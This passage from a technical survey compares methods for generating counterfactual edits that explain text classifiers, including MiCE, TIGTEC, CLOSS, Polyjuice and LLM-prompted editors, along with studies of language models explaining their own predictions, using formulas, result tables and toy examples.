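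Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with human ones. They used 76 IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse the true label, and whose edits also changed the classifier's prediction. The average minimality was 0.149 for the human edits and 0.179 for MiCE's. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. Ross and colleagues suggest that a single text may have several informative edits. The low overlap is also unsurprising because the human editors were trying to change what a reader would think, while MiCE tries only to change the classifier's prediction.

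The method is slow because T5 has to generate up to 60 edited texts in the first round and up to 180 in each later round. An average IMDB review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds to edit. T5 was also trained to fill gaps in texts with only 15% of the tokens hidden, and when far more are hidden, it sometimes fails to produce usable fillings for every gap. When this happens, MiCE keeps the usable fillings and restores the original words in the other gaps.

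A more serious weakness of these edits as explanations is that some of the changes may be unnecessary. At a minimality of 0.173, an edit to a 230-word review changes about 40 words. Perhaps three of those changes would have been enough, but MiCE does not test whether part of a successful edit would work on its own. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the computation the search requires.

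### TIGTEC

Bhan and colleagues designed TIGTEC to change less of the text and to return several different edits. Its masked language model receives no label. It proposes words that fit the context, and a cost function selects the ones that move the prediction towards the target class y′ without taking the text too far from the original. For an original text x and an edited text z,

cost(z) = −[ p(y′ | z) − α · d(z, x) ]

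d(z, x) = ½ (1 − similarity(z, x))

where the similarity is the cosine between two sentence vectors and α determines how much distance counts. Lower costs are better. The search proceeds as follows, with the settings from the main experiment:

1. Put the original text into a queue that is sorted by cost.
2. Take the text with the lowest cost from the queue, rank its tokens by importance and select the top four.
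3. Mask each of these four tokens in turn. Take the 50 most likely replacements from the masked language model, compute the cost of each resulting text and keep the four cheapest.
4. Accept a kept text if its target probability is at least 1/k + margin, where k is the number of classes. Otherwise put it into the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are three accepted texts or the search reaches its limit.

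The search builds a tree with the original text at the root. Each branch replaces one token, so texts further from the root usually differ more from the original. Rejected texts stay in the queue, so the search can return to one that looked unpromising earlier. Each pass through steps 2 to 4 needs 200 classifier outputs and adds at most 16 texts to the tree.

The margin excludes edits that barely cross the decision boundary. With two classes and a margin of 0.15, the classifier must give the target class a probability of at least 0.65. With more classes, an edit could reach the threshold while another class remained more probable, so Bhan and colleagues also require the classifier to predict the target class.

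In their small example, the search masks two tokens at each step, keeps two replacements for each and looks for two counterfactuals. A margin of 0.2 puts the threshold at 0.7. The search accepts "I love this movie" because the prediction has changed by a wide enough margin. It still has to find a second counterfactual, so it returns to the queue and takes the lowest-cost text, "I watch this movie". It then ranks the tokens of that sentence again and masks the top two.

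As an invented example, suppose that α is 0.3 and that "I love this movie" has a target probability of 0.95 and a similarity to the original of 0.70. Its distance is 0.15 and its cost is −(0.95 − 0.3 × 0.15) = −0.905. If "I watch this movie" has a probability of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.80, its distance is 0.10 and its cost is −0.52. The classifier already predicts positive at 0.55, so without the margin the search would have returned this second sentence, which expresses no opinion.

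The distance term has a modest influence at this setting. A drop in similarity from 1.0 to 0.6 adds only 0.06 to the cost, so the target probability usually matters more. On the toy review from the first section, TIGTEC would almost certainly prefer "gripping" to "tedious" as a replacement for "dull", but both edits pass the threshold of 0.65, and the search could return both as explanations.

TIGTEC can rank words by importance using either attention weights or SHAP. The attention weights come from the classifier's last layer, at the special position whose vector the classifier uses for its prediction. They require no extra computation, so the search can recompute them after every edit, whereas SHAP is so slow that Bhan and colleagues compute it only once per text. In their tuning runs, attention guided the search about as well as SHAP, despite its poor record of faithfully showing which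 words drive a prediction. An imperfect ranking can still work because it only has to place some useful word among the top four.

Unlike MiCE, TIGTEC can only replace one token with another, so it cannot insert "not" before an adjective or cut a clause. It also depends on the masked language model to propose a word that favours the target class. In "A dreary, ___ film", many of the 50 most likely fillers will be as negative as the original word, and the model receives no label to steer it away from them.

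### CLOSS

Although words have no intermediate values, Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, search for edits with gradient methods. Their method, CLOSS, lets the embeddings move to points where no word lies and translates the result back into words. Let e_j be the original embeddings, e′_j the altered ones, E′ all the altered embeddings together and M the classifier. CLOSS minimises

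CE(M(E′), y′) + Σ_j |e′_j − e_j|

The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class. The second term penalises any change to the original embeddings and tends to keep most of them unchanged.

The optimisation runs for 30 steps. After each step, CLOSS passes the altered embeddings through the classifier's layers and then through a language-model head, an output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary at each position. CLOSS then adds to each position's list of candidates the highest-scoring token that is neither the original nor already listed, so every position ends up with 30 candidates. The head needs retraining beforehand because the classifier's training has changed the vectors the head receives. Pope and Fern retrain it on the same 1,000 texts they want to explain, which is quick.

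A text of 80 tokens now has 2,400 candidate substitutions. CLOSS first discards most of the positions, keeping the 15% with the highest saliency. The score here is a variant of gradient times input that squares the products, so it ignores whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. That leaves 12 positions and 360 substitutions. CLOSS then estimates how useful each substitution is in combination with others. It applies random groups of six substitutions at once, half as many as there are positions, and measures how far each group moves the prediction towards the target class. If V(L) is the movement that a group L produces, the estimated Shapley value of a substitution s is

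SV(s) = average V(L) over groups with s − average V(L) over groups without s

Each group tests six substitutions together, so 300 groups are enough to test each substitution five times on average. A longer text has more substitutions but also larger groups, so the number of groups stays at 300.

Testing replacements in groups helps with redundant words, which leave-one-out misses. In the earlier example, "A dreary, lifeless film", either adjective is enough for the model to give a negative score of 1. With one harmless replacement each for "dreary", "lifeless" and "film", there are three groups of two. Replacing both adjectives lowers the score from 1 to 0, so that group has a value of 1. The other two groups don't change the score, so they have a value of 0. The groups that replace "dreary" have an average value of 0.5 and the one that does not has a value of 0, so the replacement for "dreary"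 scores 0.5. The one for "lifeless" also scores 0.5. The replacement for "film" scores 0 − 1 = −1, because a group that includes it has room to replace only one adjective.

CLOSS can still miss such pairs, because it discards positions by gradient before it tests any groups, and in this model the gradient is zero for every word. An experiment by Pope and Fern suggests that discarding positions makes CLOSS miss some edits. When they kept all positions and increased the number of groups in proportion, the share of film reviews for which CLOSS found no edit fell from 4.2% to 0.5% on RoBERTa. When they kept all positions but tested each substitution less often, the share rose to 6.2%.

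The last step is a beam search over combinations of substitutions. Starting from the unedited text, CLOSS extends each partial edit with the 15 compatible substitutions that have the highest Shapley values. It ranks the results by target probability minus the share of tokens changed, and keeps the best 15. It stops at the first text that the classifier assigns to the target class, and it never changes more than 15% of the tokens.

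Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on IMDB reviews of at most 100 words and on QNLI, where a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. On the reviews, CLOSS failed on 4.2% of them with RoBERTa and 4.1% with BERT, and its successful edits changed about 3% of the tokens. HotFlip, whose settings Pope and Fern had improved, failed on 7.1% and 4.5% and changed 4% to 5% of the tokens. On QNLI, HotFlip failed slightly less often than CLOSS. But HotFlip takes no account of how the text reads, and with RoBERTa its edited reviews had an average perplexity of 122, compared with 72 for CLOSS. Eight human judges also ranked CLOSS's edits as more grammatical than HotFlip's.

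Both unusual components contributed to these results. When Pope and Fern ranked substitutions by gradient saliency instead of Shapley values, failures on the reviews with BERT rose from 4.1% to 11.6%, and the share of tokens edited rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. When they left out the embedding optimisation, failures rose to 8.4%, but the edited texts became slightly more natural. The optimisation can evidently move embeddings into regions where the language-model head no longer predicts sensible words.

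In one edit, CLOSS changed "I loved this mini series" into "I lovedoo mini series". It works with pieces of words and cannot delete anything, so Pope and Fern suspect that it removes a sentiment by garbling the word that expresses it. Such an edit tells us something about the classifier, but the classifier is unlikely to meet text like this in practice. CLOSS also uses more queries than the improved HotFlip, averaging 537 per review for BERT against 234. The Shapley estimates take 300 of the 537. CLOSS requires full access to the classifier, which must be based on a pretrained language model.

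### A comparison on short reviews

Bhan and colleagues compared the three methods on the 1,000 short IMDB reviews used in the CLOSS experiments. The reviews average 57 words. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with an accuracy of 90.1%. They tested two versions of TIGTEC. The white-box version uses attention weights and a masked language model further trained on film reviews. The black-box version uses SHAP and an off-the-shelf masked language model.

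| Method | Success rate | Share of words changed | Similarity | Perplexity ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% | 81.1% | 1.35 |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% | 95.4% | 1.47 |
| TIGTEC, white-box | 98.2% | 4.2% | 96.8% | 1.25 |
| TIGTEC, black-box | 92.7% | 4.5% | 96.1% | 1.24 |
| Polyjuice | 60.8% | 72.2% | 55.6% | 1.09 |

In a review of average length, CLOSS changes one or two words, TIGTEC two or three, and MiCE about ten. MiCE changes more because it hides many tokens at once and uses T5 to write new phrases, which can differ a good deal from the original in meaning and length. CLOSS and TIGTEC add one substitution at a time and stop early.

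The difference between CLOSS and TIGTEC is harder to interpret. CLOSS stops as soon as the prediction changes, while TIGTEC continues until it passes the margin, which alone may require changing another word. The comparison also favours TIGTEC in some ways. Bhan and colleagues tuned its settings on IMDB, and its cost function rewards a sentence-vector similarity much like the one in the table. They also had it produce three edits per review and counted the one closest to the original, whereas MiCE and CLOSS produced only one. This last advantage is small, since the three edits still change only 4.4% of the words on average.

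The reviews are also much shorter than most. The full IMDB reviews in the MiCE experiments had about 230 tokens, and a longer review can repeat its verdict more often. TIGTEC would then have to search deeper in its tree, at 200 classifier outputs per step, and the table doesn't show how well that works. Bhan and colleagues also tested TIGTEC on a harder task, in which the classifier distinguished comedy from horror in 474 film synopses. With the margin lowered to 0.05, TIGTEC's success rate was 88.4% and it changed 8.8% of the words.

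Black-box TIGTEC is the only one of the three methods that works, as published, without access to the classifier's weights. MiCE needs gradients to find the salient words, and CLOSS needs them at two stages. Black-box access lowers TIGTEC's success rate by about five percentage points and hardly affects the size or naturalness of its edits, but SHAP adds many queries.

A success in the table means only that the classifier changed its prediction. In one negative review, TIGTEC replaced "lame" in "a very very lame teen party movie" with "realistic". The classifier switched to positive, although the review still complains of clichés and boring characters. CLOSS flipped the prediction for a rave review of a *Columbo* episode to negative by changing "best" to "worse", but left the praise for the plot and the actors in place. Very small edits are especially likely to leave this kind of contradiction.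 MiCE changes more words, which gives it more opportunity to make the text consistent, but its search doesn't require consistency.

### Polyjuice, an editor without a classifier

Polyjuice did worst in the comparison on every measure except naturalness, mainly because it was designed as a general-purpose generator that rewrites sentences without using any classifier. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built it by training GPT-2 on pairs of sentences from existing collections of counterfactuals.

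A user can steer Polyjuice with a code for the type of edit and a blank marker where the change should go. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. For *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), researchers used Polyjuice to generate 16 versions of each sentence. Polyjuice chose where to edit in eight of them, and in the other eight the researchers replaced the words that referred to a sensitive attribute with blanks. They had to remove leftover markers from some of the output.

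Nothing in this process steers Polyjuice's edits across a particular classifier's decision boundary. Polyjuice can become an explanation method if someone runs the classifier on its output and selects the edits that change the prediction most. Madsen and colleagues doubt whether such an explanation reflects the classifier well, since the classifier only filters finished texts. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Polyjuice can also use saliency scores from LIME or SHAP to place the blanks, which lets the classifier influence where the text is edited but not what fills the blanks.

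Bhan and colleagues object on more practical grounds that Polyjuice needs examples of finished counterfactuals to learn from, and nobody has written any for most classification tasks. MiCE needs only ordinary texts with labels or predictions, and TIGTEC can work without any training data.

Polyjuice's independence from any one classifier is useful for testing several classifiers on the same edited sentences, because an edit made for one may exploit a weakness that the others do not share. But Polyjuice also does not target a particular class, so it cannot supply true labels for its edits. According to *AutoCAD* (2022), people still have to label them by hand before they can be used as training data.

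## Counterfactual texts written by large language models

A large language model can write a complete edited text from a prompt. It needs no special training for this, unlike the T5 editor in MiCE, and it can insert, delete and rephrase, which TIGTEC and CLOSS cannot. But unlike these three methods, it has no direct connection to the classifier. A language model prompted to make a review positive draws on what it has learned about positive reviews, and the classifier may respond to other words. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by listing the important words in the prompt, testing the edits on the classifier, or both.

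### Finding the words for the prompt

The simplest source of important words is the language model itself. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, use it in a method called FIZLE, whose guided version consists of two prompts:

1. Give the language model the text and the class that the classifier predicted, and ask for a list of the words that caused the prediction.
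2. Ask the same language model for a counterfactual that changes only a minimal set of those words.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used FIZLE with models from Llama 2 to GPT-4o to explain DistilBERT classifiers. FIZLE is zero-shot, meaning that its prompts contain no worked examples. A naive version skips the first prompt and asks for the counterfactual directly.

The language model receives no information about the classifier except the predicted class, so its list of words is a guess about what such a classifier would respond to. When *FitCF* applied FIZLE with Llama3-8B to AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, the list included words that weren't in the article in 64.5% of cases.

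ZeroCF, which the same paper introduces, takes the words from a proxy model instead. A BERT model fine-tuned on the dataset classifies the text, and a saliency method (gradients, integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP) ranks the words by their influence on BERT's prediction. The prompt contains the text, the possible classes, BERT's prediction, the top-ranked words with a note that they might be important, and an instruction to make minimal changes that alter the class. Every word on the list now occurs in the text, but the language model can still change other words instead.

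FitCF adds worked examples, which it produces automatically:

1. Convert all texts in the dataset into sentence vectors, sort them into k clusters and pick the texts closest to the cluster centres. The clusters keep the examples varied.
2. Write a counterfactual for each of these texts with ZeroCF.
3. Classify the original and the edited text with BERT, and discard the pair if the class is the same. Continue with further texts until there are 2k pairs.
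4. Prompt the language model with these pairs, the new text, its important words and a target class.

This gives ten pairs for AG News and eight for SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. The table shows soft flip rates, where the language model that wrote the edits also judges them. ZeroCF and FitCF used LIME here.

| Dataset | Language model | FIZLE | ZeroCF | FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
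| AG News | Llama3-8B | 93.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| AG News | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| AG News | Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 23.0% | 45.0% |
| SST2 | Llama3-8B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 100% |
| SST2 | Qwen2.5-32B | 86.8% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| SST2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 92.0% | 85.0% | 96.5% |

FitCF beats FIZLE in every row of this table. It beats ZeroCF in only three of the six rows, although *FitCF* claims a consistent lead. The checked examples help Qwen2.5-72B most. Removing the important words from FitCF's prompt also lowers that model's flip rate on AG News. With plain gradients instead of LIME, FitCF reaches 77% for Qwen2.5-72B on AG News, but those edits are hardly minimal, with an average edit distance of 0.99 times the length of the original.

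### Who judges the flip

Oddly, the largest model has by far the lowest flip rates on AG News. *FitCF* explains that Qwen2.5-72B understands context better and is therefore less likely to change its classification. In one article about the housing sector, the model replaced "Wall St.'s Nest Egg" in the headline with "The Olympics", but the rest of the article was about housing and the economy, so it still belonged under business.

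This explains why the edit failed as a change of topic, but it leaves open whether Qwen2.5-72B is a strict judge or a poor editor. Each model judged only its own edits, so the flip rates depend on both how well a model edits and how strictly it judges. Llama3-8B has the highest flip rates on AG News and the lowest classification accuracy there, at 72.4%. It may write better edits or accept weaker ones. Having one model judge all the edits would separate these possibilities.

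Using a proxy adds a mismatch, because BERT supplies the important words and checks the examples but never classifies the final edit. Instead, the language model determines whether the edit counts as a flip, using a single prompt that contains the original and edited texts and a yes-or-no question about whether their classes differ. An edit that reverses a review for any competent reader therefore counts as a success even if BERT's prediction stays the same, while an edit that changes only BERT's prediction, such as replacing "dull" with "tedious", counts as a failure.

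It is therefore unclear which model such an edit explains. The saliency scores describe what BERT relies on, but the flip rate measures changes in the language model's predictions, not BERT's. *FitCF* argues that BERT and the language models classify about equally well, so using a different judge should not change the conclusions. That is reasonable for SST2, where BERT's accuracy is 92% and the language models' is between 90% and 95%. On AG News, however, BERT reaches 93% and the language models only 72% to 81%. Even models with equal accuracy can rely on different words.

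### Words beforehand or selection afterwards

A cleaner approach uses the same classifier to guide the LLM and to judge its counterfactuals. *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with BERT-based classifiers.

Classifier-guided generation (CGG) supplies information before the language model writes. It ranks the words by the classifier's gradients and puts the top 25% into the prompt, together with one worked example and that example's important words. Classifier-guided validation (CGV) gives no important words. The language model writes n candidates x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ, the classifier f labels them, and CGV keeps the candidate with the target class y′ that is closest to the original text x:

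x′ = argmin over x̂_i with f(x̂_i) = y′ of d(x̂_i, x)

Here d is the token-level Levenshtein distance. If no candidate reaches the target class, CGV returns the closest one, and the attempt counts as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues generated five candidates for each IMDB review and ten for each SNLI text. Each SNLI text pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence, and the classifier decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither.

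On IMDB, most flip rates were already high without guidance. The differences are clearer on SNLI:

| Language model | No guidance | CGG | CGV | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 40% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 44% | 75% | 63% |

Selecting among candidates greatly improved the results of all three models, while naming the important words made them worse. With CGV, Llama-3.1 came within one percentage point of MiCE's 85% and made smaller edits, averaging 3.7 tokens compared with 5.6 for MiCE.

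Much of CGV's advantage comes from having more attempts. If every attempt by Llama-3.1 had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.7% of the time. The actual rate was 84%, so the model evidently fails on some texts every time it tries.

The language models did use the words listed in the CGG prompt. On SNLI, they changed 70% to 75% of these words, compared with at most 40% when the prompt did not list them. But changing an important word does not always change the meaning. In one example, the premise described a young man "standing outside a laundromat" and the hypothesis was that a man is standing. Llama-2 changed the important word, "standing", to "stands". Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the words behind the current prediction may not be the ones that need to change to get a different prediction, as with "film" and "masterpiece" in the toy review.

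A logistic regression trained on IMDB reviews with swapped labels was used to test whether the edits follow the classifier or the language model's own knowledge. This classifier labels praise negative and criticism positive, so it was right on only 17% of ordinary test reviews. To move its prediction from negative to positive, an edit has to replace praise with criticism. The prompts used the classifier's own labels, including in the worked example, so they contained evidence of the reversal.

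With CGG, the flip rate fell from 94% to 28% for Llama-3.1 and from 97% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. With CGV, it fell less, from 99% to 76% and 79%, presumably because CGV needs only one suitable candidate out of five. Part of the drop may be due to the switch from BERT to logistic regression, but its size suggests that the language models mostly followed the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". If a classifier is accurate, text that fits those meanings usually gets the intended prediction too. An editor can therefore achieve a high flip rate while barely responding to the classifier.

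### Rounds of feedback

CGV throws failed candidates away, although a failed edit may need only one more change. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, return it to the language model for another round, in the iFlip loop outlined in the first section. The model receives the original text, the failed edit, both classes and some feedback, which can take three forms:

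- the classifier's probability for the class it currently predicts
- the most salient words according to a method such as SHAP or LIME
- written comments by the language model on its own edit

A combined version uses the probability, the SHAP words and the comments. Causal What-Ifs, a method by Narendra and Chatterjee, also revises edits repeatedly, but without feedback from the classifier. The table shows results with LLaMA3.3-70B as the editor and BERT as the classifier under study. BERT's predictions also determine whether an edit counts as a flip. The last column gives the similarity between original and edited news articles.

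| Method | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, editing the hypothesis | Similarity on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 0.69 |
| FIZLE, naive | 92.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% | 0.71 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 63.6% | 42.0% | 0.46 |
| iFlip, SHAP words | 99.6% | 86.0% | 60.6% | 0.48 |
| iFlip, comments | 99.6% | 90.0% | 68.0% | 0.53 |
| iFlip, combined | 100% | 97.5% | 60.2% | 0.46 |

Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues report a 79% relative gain in flip rate with a 5% loss in similarity. The loss is much larger on AG News, where similarity drops from about 0.7 with the single-attempt methods to about 0.5. A news topic depends on words throughout the article, so changing it takes a lot of rewriting.

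These results also help explain the puzzling Qwen2.5-72B result. With BERT as the judge, naive FIZLE using a newer model, Qwen3-32B, still flipped only 16.4% of the news articles, and its edits stayed very close to the originals (similarity 0.86). A strict language-model judge therefore can't be the only reason for low flip rates on AG News. Qwen models also seem to change too little of the text when they edit.

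Much of iFlip's gain seems to come from repeated attempts rather than feedback. With the smaller OLMo2-7B as the editor, the flip rate on AG News was 74.2% when iFlip retried failed edits without feedback, 80.2% when the feedback was the words that SHAP ranked highest, and 79.4% when it was random words. Naive FIZLE, which makes a single attempt, reached 30.8%. Of the three kinds of feedback, the comments gave the most consistent results across datasets and models, but they take much longer to generate.

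People also preferred iFlip's edits, though the sample was tiny. Three participants rated ten edited news articles from each method on a six-point scale, and iFlip with comments scored 5.1 for overall satisfaction, against 2.9 for naive FIZLE and 2.7 for CGG. Wang and colleagues found that the other methods often changed only some of the mentions of a person or organisation, so the original topic remained visible.

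### Models that explain their own predictions

A language model can also be the classifier under study. It first classifies a text, then writes an edited version meant to receive a different label. Researchers call this edit a self-generated counterfactual explanation. The model that made the prediction also writes the edit, so no proxy is needed. But a single prompt omits the last two steps of the editing loop, the test and the retry, so the model must correctly predict how it would classify the edited text without first classifying it.

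Someone else therefore has to run the test, and how they run it matters. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) give an example from school mathematics. Llama-3.1-70B correctly calculated that a care package weighs 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first amount of jelly beans from two pounds to three. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when given that problem in a new conversation. The edit therefore missed the target whether judged by the correct answer or by the model's own.

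They also ran the test in the original conversation, where the first prediction and the request for an edit were still visible. On one task, predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, 67% of Llama-3.3-70B's edits reached the target class in a new conversation and 99% in the original one. For Mistral-Small-24B, the figures were 53% and 99%. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, Llama-3.3-70B's rate instead fell from 90% in a new conversation to 77% in the original one.

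The difference arises because only a fresh context tests the explanation's claim that f(x′) = y′, meaning that the model would assign the edited text x′ to class y′ if it received only that text. In the old conversation, the prediction also depends on the earlier messages, which include the answer the edit should produce, so the model may repeat that answer regardless of x′. A person who relies on the explanation will use the model without that history. The yes-or-no question in *FitCF* has a similar flaw, because the judge receives the original text along with the edited one.

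An edit that changes the model's prediction in a fresh context may still not be the smallest edit that would. For free text, nobody can compute the closest text that would change the prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using texts with only a few possible contents. One of their three tasks was to judge whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The permitted values give 1,600 possible houses. The researchers described each house in a short text and collected the model's prediction for it in a separate prompt. This gave them the model's whole decision boundary, so they could look up whether an edit changed the prediction and which successful edit would have been closest.

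For p features, the distance between houses z and z′ is the average change as a share of each feature's range:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ_k |z_k − z′_k| / (max_k − min_k)

Bedrooms range from one to five, so one extra bedroom adds (1/4) × (1/4) = 0.0625. If z* is the closest house with the other prediction, the excess distance of an edit is

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

An excess distance of zero means the model found a minimal edit, and 0.5 means it overshot by half the width of the dataset. Mayne and colleagues tested seven language models from 2024 and 2025 with two prompts. In the open prompt, they asked only for an edit that would change the model's answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. The excess distances are averages over the edits that changed the prediction.

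| Task | Model | Flip rate, open prompt | Excess distance | Flip rate, minimal prompt | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.14 | 15% | 0.03 |
| Income | o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| House prices | o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

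With the open prompt, the edits nearly always worked but were far too large. When asked to make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Such an edit reveals little, because we would already expect the model to consider the largest houses expensive. With the minimal prompt, most edits stopped short of the boundary. The few that crossed it mostly started from inputs close to it, which explains their low excess distances. No model produced an exactly minimal edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

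Mayne and colleagues looked for simple causes of the failed edits. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under every wording, so an unstable decision boundary was not the cause. The reasoning models picked the nearest of four houses in over 98% of trials, so arithmetic was not their main obstacle either. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering pointed to a more likely cause. In 30 samples, it never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the edited text and often wrote as if some other model would classify it. Prompting it to predict its own answers raised its flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not reward a model for learning how it would behave in another conversation.

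The trade-off may be milder in free text, where a few words of praise or blame can reverse a verdict. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from September 2026, tests ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, with one billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and a two-class version of SNLI. Model size made the biggest difference. On film reviews, averaged over three kinds of prompt, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all settings, it rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but they tested no model below 27 billion parameters and measured edits against the best possible one. In free text, a large model's edit may cross the decision boundary and stay fairly close to the original but still be bigger than necessary.

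The three kinds of prompt give the model different information for writing the edit. The baseline prompt states the predicted class and asks for a minimal edit. The chat-history prompt asks for the edit in the same conversation as the prediction, but a separate prompt still asks for the class of the edited text. The rationale-guided prompts, which follow FIZLE, ask the model to list the words that caused its prediction and then change only a minimal set of them. In one example, the model listed "dull, predictable, failed, engage" for a review that called a film dull and predictable and said it "failed to engage the audience". The edited review called the film engaging and enjoyable and said it "managed to engage the audience".

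Besides flip rates, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* measures the share of changes that fall within passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. The rationale-guided prompts had the highest share in 15 of 20 settings, and their edits were also the closest to the original in 15. The paper concludes that these prompts make explanations look more human but less faithful, as measured by the flip rate. Its figures only partly support this. Averaged over all 20 settings, the flip rate is 62% for the baseline, 63% for the rationale-guided prompts and 65% for chat history. The rationale-guided prompts do lower the flip rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. On film reviews, for example, Qwen2.5-72B falls from 94% to 83%. Restricting those models to editing the words they have named rules out some edits that would have flipped the prediction,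 and the words they name match human judgement better than they match what changes the models' predictions.

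## What an edit shows about the decision boundary

Because the decision boundary lies between a text and any edit that changes its prediction, the size of the edit limits how far away the boundary can be. Let d\*(x) be the distance from a text x to the nearest text that the classifier puts in another class. Then, for any successful edit z,

d\*(x) ≤ d(x, z)

If MiCE flips a review by changing 40 words, the boundary is at most 40 word changes away, though it may be only one.

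A few more queries can locate a crossing more precisely. Making the 40 changes one at a time eventually moves the text out of its original class, so at least one change must take it across the boundary. Bisection finds such a change in about six queries by testing the text with the first 20 changes, then the first 10 or 30, and so on. This gives two texts that differ by one word and receive different predictions. Making the changes in another order may give a different pair, so the word that changes the prediction isn't necessarily the main reason for the original one.

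### What one edit leaves open

A successful edit doesn't prove that a smaller one would have failed. Ross and colleagues suggest a limited standard, under which an edit is minimal if no smaller subset of its changes would flip the prediction. Checking an edit with three changes means testing six smaller combinations, but an edit with 40 changes has about a trillion. An edit that meets the standard may still not be the closest, because fewer changes to other words might also flip the prediction. Ruling out a closer edit takes an exhaustive search, which is practical only for inputs as restricted as the house descriptions that Mayne and colleagues used.

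The edited words also need not be the only cause of the original prediction. The toy model gives "A dull film with superb costumes" a sum of −0.5 and predicts negative. If "breathtaking" has a weight of +2.2, at least three quite different one-word edits make the prediction positive:

| Edit | Sum | P(positive) | Reason it suggests for the negative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" → "French" | 1.5 | 0.82 | the review calls the film dull |
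| "film" → "masterpiece" | 2.0 | 0.88 | the review does not praise the film itself |
| "superb" → "breathtaking" | 0.2 | 0.55 | the praise for the costumes is too weak |

Each edit has a minimality of 1/6, and each suggested reason is correct but incomplete, since any large enough increase in the sum changes the prediction. Someone who saw only the last edit might conclude that the model bases its predictions mainly on costumes.

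A set of varied edits makes this mistake less likely. In their survey, Wang and colleagues favor diversity for this reason, since each revision can expose a different logic behind the prediction. But the edits need to vary in what they reveal about the classifier. Replacing "dull" with "gripping", "thrilling" and "absorbing" gives three edits that all show the same thing. Word-level distance partly captures this difference, since the "gripping" and "thrilling" versions are one word apart, while the "gripping" and "masterpiece" versions are two words apart.

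One flip also doesn't show how the classifier treats similar texts. Replacing "dull" with "French" flips the prediction for the toy review, but in "A dull film with ugly costumes", where "ugly" has a weight of −1.6, the same replacement leaves P(positive) at 0.17. The edit therefore doesn't support a general rule about "dull", although an explanation such as "the model predicted negative because of 'dull'" is easy to read as one.

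### Ranking the changes within an edit

Long edits are hard to read because they mix decisive changes with incidental ones. Counterfactual Feature Importance, which the researchers behind TIGTEC introduced in 2023, scores each change by how much it contributed to the flip. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes a simple way to compute it, which is to apply integrated gradients with the original text as the baseline. If e_i and e′_i are the embeddings at position i before and after the edit, and y′ is the new class, the score is

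h_i = (e′_i − e_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_{e_i} p(y′ | x + α(z − x)) dα

Positions that the edit didn't change score zero. The scores add up to the total change in the probability of y′ because integrated gradients satisfy completeness.

Suppose an edit turns the toy review into "A gripping film with splendid costumes", where "splendid" has a weight of +1.7. P(positive) rises from 0.38 to 0.97. The first replacement adds 3.8 to the sum and the second adds 0.2, so they score 0.56 and 0.03. A reader can ignore the second change, or restore "superb" and confirm that the prediction stays positive.

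That check matters because the scores have the weaknesses of integrated gradients. The line between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no word. If either of two changes would have been enough alone, both can get substantial scores even though only one was needed. The formula also requires the two texts to match position by position. TIGTEC's edits preserve this match, but MiCE can insert or delete words, and someone then has to decide how to align the texts.

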